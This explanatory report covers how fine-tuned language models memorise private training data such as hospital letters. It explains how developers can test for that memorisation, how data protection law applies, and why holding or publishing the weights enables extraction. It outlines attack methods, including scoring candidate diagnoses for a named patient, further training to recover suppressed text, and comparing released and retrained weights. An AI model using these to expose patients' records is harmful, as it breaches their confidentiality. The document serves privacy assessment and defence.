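The team can then use the raw weights to measure the probability of each passage in all 50,000 letters, counting near-copies as well as exact ones. This takes about 20 million tokens, a fifth of what the model processed in fine-tuning. Testing only a sample would save little computation and give much weaker evidence. If the model reproduced none of 1,000 randomly chosen letters, it could still be able to reproduce as many as 0.3 per cent of the full set, or 150 letters.

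The team then tests questions that a relative or neighbour might ask. It gives the model a patient's name, age and street, and measures how much probability the model assigns to her real diagnosis. To apply the EDPB's with-and-without comparison, the team can train ten more versions of the model, each leaving out a different tenth of the patients, so that every patient has one version trained without her letters. Finally, the team should repeat the tests after rounding the weights and after some further training, since either can bring back text that a model seemed to have lost.

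| Evidence | Does it justify a lower restriction? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses to discuss patients | No, because the weights may still hold the letters |
| The hospital removed names before training | Not alone, because a rare illness and a village can identify someone |
| Nothing came out of 1,000 sampled letters | No, because about 150 letters could still be extractable |
| A membership test does little better than chance on average | No, because an average can hide a few exposed patients |
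| Tests on all the letters and all the patients find nothing beyond the comparison letters and models | Yes, for hospital staff using it through a monitored service |
| The same results, from a model trained with a strict differential privacy guarantee for each patient | Possibly enough to share the weights outside the hospital |

The last two rows differ because a hospital can withdraw a service when someone discovers a better attack, but it can't recall a published file. Differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet, although ε has to be much smaller than the 2 discussed earlier if the secret is a diagnosis with only two likely values. Membership tests need separate attention if the hospital chose the letters for a reason that doesn't appear in them, for instance because all the patients later joined a trial for people with HIV.

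If someone extracts a letter, the CNIL expects the hospital to consider whether this is a data breach, which it may have to report within 72 hours. The CNIL could also order the hospital to retrain or withdraw the model. A hospital that tested thoroughly and kept records may not be at fault if an unforeseeable technique made the extraction possible.

A patient who asks for erasure would also have a stronger case here than the public figure in CNIL's example, because the hospital can delete her letters and repeat the fine-tuning from the original open-weight model, which costs far less than training a large model from scratch. The hospital would have to replace every copy of the old weights as well.

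The hospital could avoid most of this work if it only wanted a model that writes in the style of its letters. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, who thought model weights stored no personal data, still advised organisations to fine-tune on synthetic data where it is suitable. Doctors could write or edit a few thousand training letters about invented patients, and the software could retrieve a real patient's records when her doctor asks for them.

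## What does someone gain by holding the weights?

A hospital that runs a chatbot as a service for its doctors can filter the answers, limit the number of questions, keep a log and switch the service off. These controls don't affect a contractor who copies the weights file and runs the model at home, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

### Querying a model and holding it

Someone who has the weights needs little else to use them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements: the network's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, generating a 50-token continuation 100,000 times costs at most $25, excluding the cost of processing the prompts. Someone without the weights would have to send those requests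 to a company that runs the model, which could notice 100,000 nearly identical requests in its logs and block the sender. RAND also recommends limiting requests from any one set of credentials.

Exact probabilities are a bigger advantage. A person who sees only a model's output has to estimate a passage's probability by counting how often it appears, which takes millions of attempts if the probability is one in a million. Someone with the weights can get the exact probability, however small, by running the passage through the model once. They can also train the model further. With Llama 3.1 405B, further training brought back text that its chatbot training had suppressed.

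Some customers have part of this power without holding the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access from fully closed models to models with public weights, data and code. In between, some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and RAND notes that a public interface may also return token probabilities. Javier Rando recovered memorised newspaper text from ChatGPT using only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But a company can monitor these customers and close their accounts.

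Access to the weights also helps people whose work is in the training data. A novelist can measure how much of her book an open-weight model has memorised without asking the developer's permission, which she usually can't do with a closed model.

### Confirming a document and discovering one

How serious a data leak is depends on what the person with the weights already knows. Someone who has a document can test whether the model memorised it, as Cooper and colleagues did for four books using calibrated thresholds. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. When the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold, 46.4 per cent of the first book and 28.4 per cent of the second still passed. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its overlapping passages passed the original threshold.

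A person without the books could not have found most of this text. Even above the higher thresholds, some passages had probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ or less. Generating one of those would probably cost trillions of dollars at RAND's price, and the person would then have to recognise it among all the other output.

How much the weights help depends largely on how many possible answers there are, and on whether the person can check a guess:

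| Secret | What the person already has | Possible answers | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has memorised a known book | The full text | Yes or no | A precise measurement |
| A known patient's diagnosis | Her name and address | Perhaps 1,000 | A score for every possible diagnosis |
| A random eight-character password | The name of the account | About 218 trillion | A shorter list of guesses |
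| A letter about an unknown patient | Nothing | Practically unlimited | Unlimited private attempts, but no proof that a result is real |

In the first case the person already has the text, so they can't gain it from the weights. They may still learn from the weights that a developer used the book, which could matter in a lawsuit.

A diagnosis is different because someone can find it by testing a short list of guesses. The former husband from the earlier example could compare the probabilities the model assigns to 1,000 illnesses in a sentence about his ex-wife. Common illnesses would score well for anyone, so he would learn something about her only if one illness scored clearly higher for her than for similar people.

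There are far too many possible passwords to score them all. But their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million of them can each have a probability of at least one in a million. If the model gives the real password at least that probability, it must be among the million likeliest candidates. A login page that locks after ten wrong guesses would still stop most people from finding it, but an attacker with an encrypted file on their own computer can make unlimited guesses. The account's owner can also make the memorised password worthless by changing it, which a patient can't do with a memorised diagnosis.

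A letter about an unknown patient can't be checked the way a password can, by trying it on a login page. Suppose someone uses the hospital's model to generate 10,000 letters, ten of which closely match real ones, and a comparison with the original open-weight model flags half of the real letters and 1 per cent of the invented ones. About 105 letters are flagged, all equally believable, and only five are real. A telephone directory might confirm that a patient exists, but not that she has the illness, because the model can attach an invented illness to a real name. The person with the weights may never know which five letters are real, but publishing all 105 would still harm the five patients and perhaps many others.

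### Stealing the weights or stealing the data

A thief who mainly wants the hospital's letters would do better to steal the letters than the weights. At about 4 bytes per token, all 50,000 letters take up 80 megabytes. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them take up 16 gigabytes, 200 times as much, and contain only the parts of the letters that the model memorised.

For a model trained on the web, the dataset is usually larger than the weights. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes and a rumour that its training data exceeded 10 terabytes, which would make the data only a few times larger. The ratio is much higher for Llama 3.1 70B.

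| | Weights | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Size for Llama 3.1 70B | 140 gigabytes | About 60 terabytes |
| Size for the hospital's fine-tuned model | 16 gigabytes | 80 megabytes |
| Completeness | Memorised passages only | Every document |
| How to read it | Run the model and work out which output is real | Open the files and search them |
| Other value to a thief | A working model | Material for training one, at great expense |

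Stolen weights are therefore most dangerous as a source of data when the dataset is harder to get than the weights. The hospital might keep its letters in a locked archive but put copies of the model on laptops in every clinic. It might also delete old letters on schedule and forget that a model trained on them is still in use.

RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for defenders, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. It recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying Llama 3.1 70B would take more than five months. But a 400-token letter is about 1.6 kilobytes, so an ordinary answer could carry it out in a fraction of a second. The limit would also do little to protect a small adapter, since one with a million parameters takes up about 2 megabytes and could be copied in under four minutes.

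Small secrets in general are hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's work to the methods developers use to build better models. They point out that a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but an employee can give away a method in conversation. A memorised letter can likewise leak without anyone copying a large file. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

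### What the security rules protect

RAND defined five security levels, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. A system at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. At Level 5, a company could plausibly claim to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though in 2024 RAND thought nobody could achieve this yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to specify Level 5, draws on American standards for buildings that hold secret intelligence.

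RAND is mainly concerned that a thief would gain the model's capabilities. The weights combine the results of expensive computing, data and research, and a thief can use the finished model without restrictions. RAND calls the confidentiality of training data important but leaves it out of its study, reasoning that developers often collect the data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and so have less exclusive control over it. This reasoning is sound for web pages but doesn't extend to private records such as a hospital's letters.

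AI companies have mostly followed the same approach. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections aim to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. The company's plans, published in October 2024, included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, giving researchers tools that don't expose the weights directly, and planting fake weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Such measures also protect any memorised text in the weights.

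Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) links the security it recommends to what a model can do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could help expert teams develop new weapons far deadlier than past ones, or automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's Level 4. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, though Anthropic says it considers other risks important too. The company had revised the policy twice more by the end of May 2026.

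*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives another example, quoting a developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient at specified dangerous tasks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives similar reasons for building special hardware to protect weights: theft of intellectual property, misuse and national security.

Governments also decide which models to regulate mainly by capability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53*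 (2025). If someone stole a model and published patients' letters from it, that alone would not meet the definition.

In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks may influence standards elsewhere. Its security chapter, which covers models that could pose "systemic risk", exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is already available for download. This makes sense for protecting capability, because a thief could download the better model instead, but not for protecting training data, because the better model doesn't contain the same letters.

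These rules may protect training data, since securing a weights file protects everything in it. But whether a model is covered doesn't depend on how sensitive its training data is. A leading model trained only on public web pages may need protection from foreign intelligence services, while the hospital's small model falls outside the rules for advanced AI. Protection for the hospital's letters depends on data protection law, medical confidentiality and the hospital's decision to apply the letters' restrictions to the weights.

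### Why an open release can't be undone

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would gain by stealing them. Hosting sites can remove the file, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that copies will remain on private computers and other sites. The developer can't make people who have copies install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible. RAND says that securing particular copies no longer has any value once a model is public.

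A leak can have the same result. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably. One was Meta's first Llama, which leaked in 2023. Its largest version had memorised parts of the first *Harry Potter* book. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if passing on a file that the developer had shared with selected users counts as a leak but not as theft.

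Publishing a corrected version can create a new risk for the person it was meant to protect. Suppose the hospital publishes its model, then retrains it without one woman's letters and publishes it again. Anyone with both files can compare a model trained on her letters with an almost identical one that wasn't. In the OLMo 2 experiment, such a comparison sometimes detected a document that the model had seen only once. Someone who already had one of her letters might therefore be able to confirm that the hospital had removed it.

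The danger from a published model's memorised data can grow over time, even if its capabilities become less dangerous as better models appear. Beam search already recovers text that random sampling misses, and future methods may extract more from weights that people download today. Developers should therefore decide whether to publish based on what the weights have memorised, including passages that nobody can yet extract.

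The harm also depends on whether the text is available elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging an open release by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. By the same reasoning, a model that can recite a novel already on pirate sites discloses very little, while one that can recite a letter found only in a hospital's records discloses text that was not available before.

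Unlike later attackers, the developer has the training data and can test each document directly. Testing every document could cost up to $75 million at RAND's price for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the developer would probably test only the most sensitive ones. Testing all the hospital's letters, which total 20 million tokens, would cost at most about $100.
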